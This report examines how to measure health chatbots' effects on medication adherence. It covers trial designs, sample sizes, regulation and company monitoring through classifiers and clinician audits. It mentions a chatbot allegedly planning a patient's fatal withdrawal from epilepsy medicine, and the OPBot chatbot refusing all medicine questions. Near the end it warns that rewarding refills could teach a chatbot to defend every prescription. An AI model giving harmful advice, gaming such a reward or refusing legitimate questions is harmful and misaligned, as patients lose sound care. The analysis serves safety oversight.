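Researchers can't stop a comparison group from using publicly available chatbots, but they can randomly choose whom to encourage to use them. *Developing a Digital Marketplace for Family Planning* describes this design in a pilot trial of a service open to everyone in Bungoma County, Kenya. The researchers enrolled 112 women and texted an invitation to try the service to a randomly chosen half. Some invited women would ignore the message and some uninvited women would find the service themselves, but the comparison works as long as the invitation raises use.

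A pharmacy could send half of its new statin patients a link to a chatbot and suggest they ask it about any side effects. The other half would get a message of the same length with a link to the usual leaflet. After a year, researchers would compare refills between the two groups, counting all patients whether or not they used the chatbot. They would then divide the difference in adherence by the difference in chatbot use, as in the Sichuan experiment, to estimate the effect on users for the forecast.

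Random invitations remove the main weakness of the surveys, which is that people decide for themselves whether to ask a chatbot. Some bias can remain, because a message that mentions side effects could worry patients who never open the link. Both messages should therefore mention side effects in the same words.

The result also applies only to people who used the chatbot because of the invitation. The woman with the aching thighs would have asked a chatbot anyway, so the trial would provide little information about patients like her. To study them, researchers could recruit people when they have a question. For example, when patients type a question about side effects into a pharmacy website, the site could randomly assign them either a chatbot or a page written by pharmacists. Nearly everyone assigned the chatbot would use it.

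### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that 50 per cent of patients would be adherent without the chatbot and 45 per cent with it. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of adherent patients in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk, and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. If the shares are 0.50 and 0.45, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,560, or about 1,600 patients per group.

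That assumes everyone in one group uses the chatbot and nobody in the other does. If the invitation raises use by only 17 percentage points, as it did in Sichuan, a 5-point fall among users becomes a fall of 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 points between the groups. The required number rises with the square of the dilution:

1,600 ÷ 0.17² ≈ 55,000 patients per group

| Difference in chatbot use between the groups | Patients needed per group |
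|---|---|
| 100 points | 1,600 |
| 50 points | 6,400 |
| 30 points | 18,000 |
| 17 points | 55,000 |
| 10 points | 160,000 |

The central forecast is even harder to test, because it assumes a net fall of only 2 points among users. Detecting that would take about 9,800 patients per group if everyone in one group used the chatbot, and about 340,000 if the invitation raised use by 17 points. Only a national pharmacy chain, insurer or health service could run the larger trial. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for researchers running randomised trials, recommends testing how the required sample size changes with each critical assumption and being pessimistic about take-up.

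Trials already under way are far smaller. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) describes a registered Chinese trial with about 50 visits in each of three groups. The researchers plan to measure consultation time, diagnostic accuracy and physicians' reliance on AI, but not adherence. Even if they did, a comparison of two groups of 50 could reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more.

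The calculation also assumes that the chatbot affects all users equally. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* shows that the required sample can be smaller if the people with the largest effects are the most likely to take part. But if a chatbot leads six users in 100 to stop treatment and another six to continue when they would otherwise have stopped, the average effect is zero, and comparing averages won't reveal either change, however large the sample.

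For the same reason, a trial's overall result cannot separate the two assumed inputs in the forecast. A net fall of 2 points could mean that 6 per cent stopped and 4 per cent continued because of the chatbot, or that 3 per cent stopped and 1 per cent continued. Researchers could partly separate the two by asking all patients, before randomisation, how likely they are to be taking the medicine in a year. If a chatbot affects patients who firmly intend to continue, it will mostly be by causing them to stop, whereas it has more opportunity to persuade those who already want to stop to continue. The trial would need to be larger so that each subgroup could be analysed separately.

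### Staggered introduction across clinics

A health system that plans to offer a chatbot everywhere could introduce it in stages. For example, 24 clinics could start in four groups of six, three months apart, in random order. Researchers would compare the change in each clinic's refills after its start date with the change at clinics still waiting. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, accounts for stable differences between clinics, such as older patients or stricter doctors. Because whole clinics start together, doctors are also less likely to treat comparison patients differently after learning from chatbot users.

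A stepped-wedge trial is more vulnerable to changes over time. By the last stage every clinic has the chatbot, so anything else that happened late in the study could look like an effect of the chatbot. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* therefore recommends adjusting for each period of the study. But the chatbot's effect may also grow as patients get used to it or fade as they lose interest. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, warn that the usual analysis, which assumes an immediate and constant effect, can then be severely misleading.

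Staff also know whether their clinic has the chatbot, and may recruit different patients once it does. *Role of recruitment bias in stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* advises extra safeguards in such cases. The simplest is to include every patient with a statin prescription automatically, so that staff do not choose who takes part.

Patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than a patient chosen at random. In an ordinary trial that randomises whole clinics, researchers multiply the sample size by:

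1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × correlation between patients at the same clinic

In J-PAL's example, having 50 people per cluster and a correlation of 0.07 more than quadruples the required sample. The correlation for adherence may be lower, but clinics usually have far more than 50 patients on statins. The calculation is more complicated for stepped-wedge trials, because each clinic also serves as its own comparison.

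### Linking conversations to pharmacy refills

Neither design shows what the chatbot told a patient. To find out, researchers need her conversations and refill dates, and her consent to link them. They could then check whether she asked about muscle pain before or after missing a refill, and whether the chatbot advised her to call her doctor.

Researchers have already collected complete chatbot histories. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported their ChatGPT histories, and a program on their own computers removed names and email addresses before upload. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which examines the privacy risks in such data, started from 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people recruited in the same way. Linking histories to refill records would be harder, because somebody has to know which history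 belongs to which pharmacy customer. An independent organisation could keep that information and give researchers only the matched records.

With conversation histories, researchers don't have to rely on patients' memories of what they asked and were told, but the histories don't make patients who asked a chatbot comparable to those who didn't. A woman who asks whether statins cause muscle pain probably has muscle pain, and might have stopped taking them even if she hadn't asked. Patients who volunteer their histories may also be unusual. KFF found that 77 per cent of Americans were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as were 65 per cent of those who had shared their own. Patients who hide their chatbot use from their doctors may be especially reluctant to share their histories with researchers, and some conversations will be missing because patients deleted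 them or used another chatbot.

Linking patients' chatbot conversations to their refill records is most useful inside a randomised trial. Everyone's refill records would show whether the chatbot changed adherence, and the conversations of patients who agree to share them would help to explain why. Researchers should ask for this consent before randomisation, because patients' decisions might otherwise depend on which group they were in.

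### Comparison groups that already use chatbots

In a new trial, many patients in the comparison group would use chatbots on their own. If 60 per cent of invited patients and 43 per cent of the comparison group asked a chatbot about their statin, the difference would still be 17 points and the trial would still need 55,000 patients per group. That difference is likely to shrink as more people use chatbots.

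A larger sample does not solve the problem of uninvited patients also using chatbots. Suppose the invited patients use a chatbot that explains side effects carefully, while the others use one that lists fifteen warnings. The trial would then compare two chatbots, so a good result for the invited group would not show that using a chatbot is better than using none. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the general point that uneven crossover, in which patients in one group get the other group's treatment, can make the result too high or too low however many people take part.

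Researchers should record which chatbots patients in both groups use, how often, and whether they ask about the medicine in the trial. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* suggests checking midway how many people are following their assigned treatment, with the option of recruiting more participants. In a chatbot trial, researchers should check within the first few months, while they can still strengthen the invitation to use the chatbot.

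Excluding people who already use chatbots would increase the difference in chatbot use between the groups, but the remaining patients would be older and less interested in chatbots than the people the forecast is about. Where nearly everyone uses a chatbot, randomising patients between two versions would be more useful. One version might list side effects, while the other also explains how common they are and what to do before the next tablet. This trial could show which kind of answer keeps more patients on treatment, but not the total effect of chatbots on adherence.

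### Models that change during a study

A developer can replace a chatbot's model several times in a year. In a trial that randomises individual patients, these changes do not make the groups unequal, because patients who join in the same month have the same models available. The measured effect is an average over the versions in use during the trial and may not apply to the next version.

The problem is worse when clinics start in stages. Suppose an update in September makes the chatbot less likely to agree with patients who want to stop taking their medicine. Clinics that started in January would have used the old version for eight months, while those that started in October would never have used it. Researchers who ignored the update might conclude that the chatbot becomes more helpful the longer a clinic uses it.

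A research team that runs its own chatbot can keep the model fixed, but may end up with good evidence about a model that is no longer in use. If the model changes, the team should record which version gave each answer. Donated ChatGPT histories make this possible because the exported data include the model used and the time of each message (*Bowling with ChatGPT*, 2026). The team could also ask the chatbot the same 100 questions about statins every week. If the answers changed suddenly, the team could separately analyse patients who joined before and after the change.

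### What to measure and when

Follow-up for a long-term medicine should last at least a year, but most chatbot trials stop too early or measure only opinions. The benefit of the Nudge text messages shrank between three and twelve months. After British press coverage of statins, more patients than usual stopped taking them, and this increase lasted about six months.

| Outcome | Source | When |
|---|---|---|
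| Chatbot use, in every group | Short survey, plus conversation histories from patients who consent | At the start, then at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months |
| Whether the patient starts treatment | First collection from the pharmacy | 30 days after the prescription |
| Proportion of days covered | Pharmacy records | 3, 6 and 12 months |
| Dates of stopping and restarting | Pharmacy records | Throughout the year |
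| Reason for stopping, and whether a clinician knew | Phone call to a random sample | Within a month of a missed refill |
| Trust in the patient's own clinician, and decisional conflict | Short Wake Forest scale and Decisional Conflict Scale | At the start, then at 3 and 12 months |
| Hospital admissions and a relevant test, such as cholesterol | Medical records | 12 months |

The main outcome should be the proportion of days covered at 12 months, calculated over the whole year for every patient, including those who stop. The three-month figure is informative only if patients collect a month's tablets at a time. A cholesterol test helps identify patients who collect their statin but do not take it.

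Researchers also have to decide how long a gap counts as stopping. Matthews and colleagues used 28 days because, in earlier records, 90 per cent of prescriptions were followed by another within that time. They warn that a patient who lowers her own dose can appear to have stopped, because her tablets last longer. The phone call can reveal the lower dose, but it may also prompt her to restart, just as a conversation with the doctor led the patient on metformin to resume it. Calling only a random sample of patients, in the same way in every group, limits the distortion.

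### Sorting warranted from unwarranted non-adherence

Refill records can't show whether a patient was right to stop a medicine. Clinicians could judge this from a short case file containing her diagnoses, other medicines, test results and symptoms, her reasons for stopping, and what mattered to her.

Two clinicians, ideally a doctor and a pharmacist, would read each file separately without knowing which group the patient was in or whether she had used a chatbot. They would classify her decision to stop treatment as warranted, unwarranted or impossible to judge, and a third clinician would settle disagreements. The file should end on the day she stopped, because a reviewer who knew she had a heart attack six months later would be more likely to call the decision a mistake.

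Blinding will sometimes fail because a patient may repeat a chatbot's phrases or mention that it told them to stop. A research assistant should edit such clues out of the file. Reviewers should also guess each patient's group after giving their verdict. If they guess right much more often than expected by chance, their opinion of chatbots could have influenced the verdicts.

They should also review a random sample of adherent patients, because some people continue a medicine they should stop. If the woman with the aching thighs developed severe weakness and dark urine, and a chatbot told her she could keep taking her statin, her refill record would be perfect despite a serious error.

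Results should be reported as counts out of everyone in each group, not as percentages of those who stopped. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Offered the chatbot | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Adherent | 450 | 500 |
| Non-adherent, warranted | 170 | 100 |
| Non-adherent, unwarranted | 380 | 400 |

In the group offered the chatbot, 70 more patients stopped taking their medication for good reasons than in the other group, and 20 fewer stopped for bad reasons. Adherence is therefore 5 percentage points lower in the group offered the chatbot, which would look like harm if refill records were the only data.

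## What companies that offer health chatbots should monitor

A trial of how a chatbot affects whether patients keep taking long-term medicines would last at least a year. Companies and health systems that offer chatbots already have records of conversations in which patients ask about stopping a medicine. They seem to publish almost nothing about what those patients did next, and American law does not clearly require them to find out. Monitoring could catch some harmful advice sooner than a trial, but they would have to find rare mistakes among millions of ordinary answers without training the chatbot to defend every prescription.

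### What the companies publish now

OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January and opened it to American adults on the web and iOS in July, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reports a further expansion in November. About 230 million people a week discuss their health with ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI figure that Chen and colleagues cite. If one in 100,000 of them stopped taking a medicine they needed because of an answer, that would be 2,300 people a week.

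OpenAI's public evidence is mostly about the quality of its chatbot's answers. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports the company's claim that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. Better answers should help patients, but the test does not measure what patients do after reading them. The 70-year-old man on ramipril could get an excellent answer about his dizziness and still stop taking his tablets. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on adherence or whether users sought care after a conversation.

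In Google's trial of a visit-preparation agent, the follow-up survey asked whether users had seen a clinician but did not ask about adherence. Clinicians rated 93.7 per cent of the conversations they reviewed as safe at every step, but they reviewed only completed conversations, and 42 per cent of all conversations ended early. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may be too favourable if users left because the chatbot served them badly.

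There are no well-known figures of this kind from Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon either. Any of these companies may collect such data without publishing it.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it means for a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| American medical device law | In force | Applies only if the chatbot, or one of its functions, counts as a device |
| FDA discussion paper | Ideas for comment | No new duties |
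| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Requires monitoring and incident reports if the maker intends a medical use |
| California's AB 489 | In force | Bans any suggestion that a licensed professional is providing the care |
| Utah's clinical AI draft | Proposal for the 2027 session | Could make some developers liable for malpractice |

In the United States, a company's legal duties for a health chatbot depend mainly on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the chatbot as a medical device. In January 2026, Marty Makary, then head of the agency, suggested that it would leave most chatbots alone. MeriTalk quotes him as saying "we're not going to outrun that lion" about tools that simply provide information, like ChatGPT or Google, although he also said the agency should guard against major safety concerns. The agency exempts some software that helps health professionals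 make decisions, but the exemption does not clearly cover chatbots that advise patients.

Martin (2026), a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that ChatGPT Health is already an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring patients. OpenAI describes more modest uses, such as explaining a doctor's note or preparing questions for an appointment. Regulators may agree with Martin if they give more weight to how people use a product than to how the company describes it.

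The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) describes a possible way to grade a tool's risk, based on how strongly the tool directs people to act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The agency states that the paper changes no policy. A general-purpose chatbot is hard to grade as a whole because it may give one user information, such as "ramipril can cause dizziness", and also direct a dangerous action, such as telling someone with epilepsy to "stay at zero tomorrow" when they ask about their medication dose.

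Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency left open which chatbot functions count as medical devices. Formal policy could take years, since the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and did not issue the main guidance until several years later.

The paper includes ideas for how to monitor tools after release, such as repeating tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks these measures may require new legal powers. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. It is already trying something similar in a pilot programme called TEMPO, which exempts companies from authorisation before release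 while they collect data from real use (MedTech Dive).

Respondents to the paper still disagree about who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be held responsible for safety and performance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asks the FDA to leave out tools that do not meet the legal definition of a device, which might exclude the chatbots most patients use.

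The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. The maker must collect evidence on how the product performs after sale and report serious incidents. A company that offers its chatbot only as a source of general information may not have these duties, even if patients use it to make decisions about their medication.

American states are regulating AI in health care faster than the federal government. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that 22 states had passed 33 such laws by the end of July. California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, bars developers and deployers from using words or design features that imply that a licensed professional is providing care, and licensing boards can penalise violations. The law might stop a chatbot from calling itself "Dr Alex", but it does not require anyone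 to check whether users stop taking their medicines.

Utah's draft, published on 24 November 2026, goes much further. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review" could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. Anyone who controls such a system, including its developer, could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider. It is uncertain whether the draft would cover a general-purpose chatbot that tells users what is probably wrong with them.

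Under the draft, meaningful review requires a licensed clinician to assess each answer before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample or checking answers afterwards does not count. The clinician audits that the FDA is considering could reveal problems with an autonomous chatbot, but they would not exempt it from Utah's restrictions.

Utah is testing Doctronic's AI for renewing prescriptions. A licensed practitioner still authorises every request, but in April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, partly because it believes renewals require clinical reassessment. Easier renewals could improve a patient's refill record while keeping her on a medicine that a blood test would have shown she should stop.

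### How drug companies monitor harm

Drug companies have clearer duties than chatbot developers. After a medicine goes on sale in the United States, its maker must report harms to the FDA, including those that follow a patient's withdrawal from the drug. It must do so within 15 days if the harm is serious and not already mentioned in the prescribing information. If the maker of Bowen Wan's epilepsy medicine learned of her death, it would probably have to report it. OpenAI seems to have no equivalent duty, although the lawsuit alleges that its chatbot planned the withdrawal.

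The main weakness of these drug reports is that they cannot show how often a harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. Regulators supplement them with large collections of medical and insurance records. Companies that offer health chatbots can count every conversation, but they usually cannot see whether a patient then stopped taking their tablets or went to hospital. To find out, they would need follow-up surveys and pharmacy refill records.

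Chatbots also change much more often than medicines, so a report about a chatbot is of limited use unless it records which version of the model gave the advice.

### Finding conversations about stopping treatment

Companies should first identify conversations in which a user considers stopping, changing or refusing prescribed treatment. Few could pay people to read every conversation, so they would use a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. It should separately flag cases in which the chatbot supports the change without involving a clinician, because asking whether to stop a statin, for example, is common and reasonable and is not in itself a sign of harm.

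When harmful advice is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's chatbot handles a million health conversations a month and gives harmful advice in 2,000 of them. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would flag 1,800 harmful conversations and 19,960 others. About 92 per cent of its flags would be false alarms.

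| | Harmful advice | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 19,960 | 21,760 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 978,040 | 978,240 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

share of alarms that are real = 1,800 ÷ 21,760 ≈ 8 per cent

About eleven in twelve alarms are false. If a clinician spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 1,800 hours a month, the full-time work of about eleven people.

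A second classifier could recheck the flagged conversations. If it kept 90 per cent of the real alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, 2,618 would remain, and 62 per cent of them would be real. Clinicians could check these in about 220 hours. However, together the classifiers would miss 380 of the 2,000 harmful conversations, compared with the 200 missed by the first alone. The improvement would be smaller if both classifiers misclassified the same conversations, such as those in which a nurse asks about a patient or a novelist asks about a character.

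The number of alarms is a poor measure of harm. If the deployer halved the number of conversations containing harmful advice, to 1,000, the first classifier would still flag 20,880 conversations, 4 per cent fewer than before. A manager who watched only the alarms might conclude that the fix had failed.

Harmful conversations that the classifier misses are also hard to count. In the example, a random check of 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably find none, because only about one in 5,000 is harmful. Deployers could instead test the classifier on invented conversations that they already know to be harmful or harmless. Some of these should span weeks, because a gradual plan like Wan's could look harmless if the classifier reads each message separately.

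The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. An automatic suggestion to call a pharmacist before changing a medicine does little harm if it is unnecessary, so the first classifier could trigger it. A phone call from a nurse is more intrusive, so a clinician should confirm the problem first.

### Auditing answers in both directions

Clinicians should also read a random sample of conversations about prescribed treatment, including abandoned ones, whether or not a classifier flagged them. If a tenth of the million conversations concern prescribed treatment, harmful advice appears in 2 per cent of those. An audit of 1,000 of them would find about 20 harmful cases, which would put the true rate between roughly 1.3 and 3.1 per cent. At five minutes per conversation, the audit would take 83 hours and give a much better estimate of the rate than counting thousands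 of alarms.

A doctor and a pharmacist could judge whether each answer was right given what the user had said. They should also note whether the chatbot asked about important missing facts, such as the ramipril patient's diarrhoea, and whether it directed the user to a clinician when necessary. Users' ratings cannot replace this audit, because in Google's trial they did not correspond to clinicians' ratings.

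Companies should separately measure whether their chatbot's answers lean toward or away from medicines and tests. Chen and colleagues counted cautions about medicines and tests, a method practical enough to apply to every answer. But a high count could reflect either bias or good medicine, so companies also need test cases for which clinicians have agreed on the right advice.

A deployer could test a chatbot on 200 cases in which the patient should keep taking a medicine until she speaks to her doctor, and 200 in which she should stop and get help immediately. The second set might include a patient on a statin who develops severe weakness and dark urine. A chatbot that told everyone to keep taking their tablets would get every case in the first set right and every case in the second wrong. A chatbot with an error rate of 4 per cent on both sets would be much safer than one with rates of 1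 per cent on the first and 20 per cent on the second. Similar pairs of sets could test whether a chatbot recommends scans and blood tests too often or too rarely.

### Finding out what users did

Companies could ask consenting users after 30 and 90 days whether they are still taking the medicine and whether a clinician knows about any change. Few people may answer, since an invitation inside the app in Google's trial produced replies for only 11 per cent of conversations.

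Suppose that 11 per cent of the users invited to a survey reply, and 6 per cent of those have stopped a medicine. The share of all invited users who have stopped one could then be anywhere from 0.7 per cent, if none of the others have, to about 90 per cent, if all of them have. Both extremes are implausible, but the company cannot tell from the survey alone where the true figure lies between them.

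A smaller survey that follows up with everyone selected would be more informative. The company could choose 300 users at random, pay them for their time and phone those who did not reply. If 70 per cent answered and 6 per cent of those had stopped, the possible range for all 300 would narrow to between 4 and 34 per cent. Interviewers could also ask why people stopped. If several described the same bad advice, that would matter more than the exact percentage.

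Companies could link conversations to pharmacy refill records if patients gave separate consent. ChatGPT Health users can already connect their medical records, so some of the technical work is done. OpenAI has promised not to use this information to train its foundation models or target advertising, but patients may not expect the company to use it to study their adherence. Refill records would show which patients had probably stopped taking their medication, but not whether the chatbot was the cause.

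### Testing updates and reporting incidents

Companies should repeat their tests before each model update, running every case several times because a chatbot's answers vary. The tests should include long conversations with a user who keeps pressing for permission to stop treatment. If a model never fails in 300 independent runs of a test, its true failure rate could be as high as 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

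A hospital that builds its chatbot on another company's model may not know when the model changes. The FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect such updates. Katten says monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the finished product. The hospital's contract could require advance notice of updates. Developers should keep retired models available to outside investigators.

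When a user dies or goes to hospital after a chatbot gives them advice about treatment, the deployer should save the conversation and the model version and have independent clinicians review them. It also needs a way to hear about such cases. Occupational therapists recorded concerns about what ChatGPT was telling Scott Winters, but a note in a patient's file does not reach OpenAI. According to RAPS, FDA advisers have suggested periodic reviews of chat transcripts, error reports to manufacturers and a central database of errors. A shared database would especially help hospitals with too few patients to notice a pattern themselves.

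The table lists a suggested threshold and response for each signal. No agreed standards exist, and Crowell & Moring report that the FDA was still asking in September 2025 what should trigger a reassessment of an AI device. The figures are starting points, and companies should adjust them once they know how much each signal normally varies.

| Signal | Denominator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
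| Chatbot helps a user hide a treatment change from a clinician | All conversations about prescribed treatment | One confirmed case | Search for similar cases and correct the model within days |
| Chatbot supports stopping or changing treatment without a clinician | Randomly audited conversations about prescribed treatment | 1 per cent, or a clear rise after an update | Restore the previous version or restrict such answers during the investigation |
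| Errors for and against medicines or tests | Test cases of each kind | Either error rate above 5 per cent, or a 5-point gap between them | Revise the model and retest it in both directions |
| Users who stopped without telling a clinician | Everyone invited to the survey, with non-responders shown separately | 5 points higher than with the previous version | Interview a random sample |
| Proportion of days covered | Consenting users with linked refills | 3 points lower than among users randomly given another version | Have clinicians review why users stopped |
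| Dangerous answer in a test before an update | All test runs | One confirmed case | Delay the update |
| Death or hospital admission after treatment advice | All users who asked about prescribed treatment | One credible report | Investigate immediately and report within 15 days |

### Privacy, cost and incentives

Monitoring means strangers may read some patients' most private conversations. In an October survey by the Pew Research Center, 51 per cent of Americans worried about privacy and data security when AI is used in health care (Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*). Legal protection is also weaker than many users may assume, because HIPAA, the American health privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps (Fortune, 2026).

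Companies can reduce the intrusion on privacy by letting software sort the conversations, removing names before clinicians read any, and publishing only totals. A rare disease and a home town may still be enough to identify a patient, so companies should tell users clearly that a clinician may read some conversations. The warning could discourage people from asking about medicines they have secretly stopped, and those people may need help most. Auditing only the conversations of users who consent would protect privacy better but would probably miss many of the same people.

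Cost is a smaller obstacle for large companies. If a clinician costs $150 an hour, checking the alarms that remain after the second classifier would cost about $33,000 per million conversations, or roughly three cents per conversation. A company with hundreds of millions of conversations could check a random tenth of its alarms and still find many problems.

A small clinic with 5,000 conversations a month would have only about 13 alarms to check, but if harmful conversations rose from five to ten, the increase could easily be due to chance. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA not to make monitoring "overly burdensome", according to 24x7. It would be reasonable to let small hospitals pool their results and leave most of the testing to the model's developer.

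The most serious objection to monitoring adherence is that a company may start trying to maximise it. If the company rewarded a chatbot whenever users kept collecting their tablets, the chatbot could learn to defend every prescription. It would be penalised even for correctly advising a patient to pause simvastatin while taking an antibiotic that interacts with it. Companies should use refill data to find conversations that need review, not to train the chatbot. Outside clinicians should write the test cases, especially if the company also sells medicines and so profits from refills.

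Companies may also avoid monitoring because it creates evidence that patients can use in court. Utah's draft could weaken this incentive not to monitor. It would presume that a clinician who relied on a wrong AI output had met the standard of care, unless a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. Hospitals and developers would not get this protection for how they chose, configured or monitored the system, so failing to look for harm might itself support a claim against them.

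Companies that fear legal claims could make their chatbots refuse all questions about medicines, as the osteoporosis chatbot OPBot did. To discourage this, they should count unnecessary refusals as errors, along with harmful answers.
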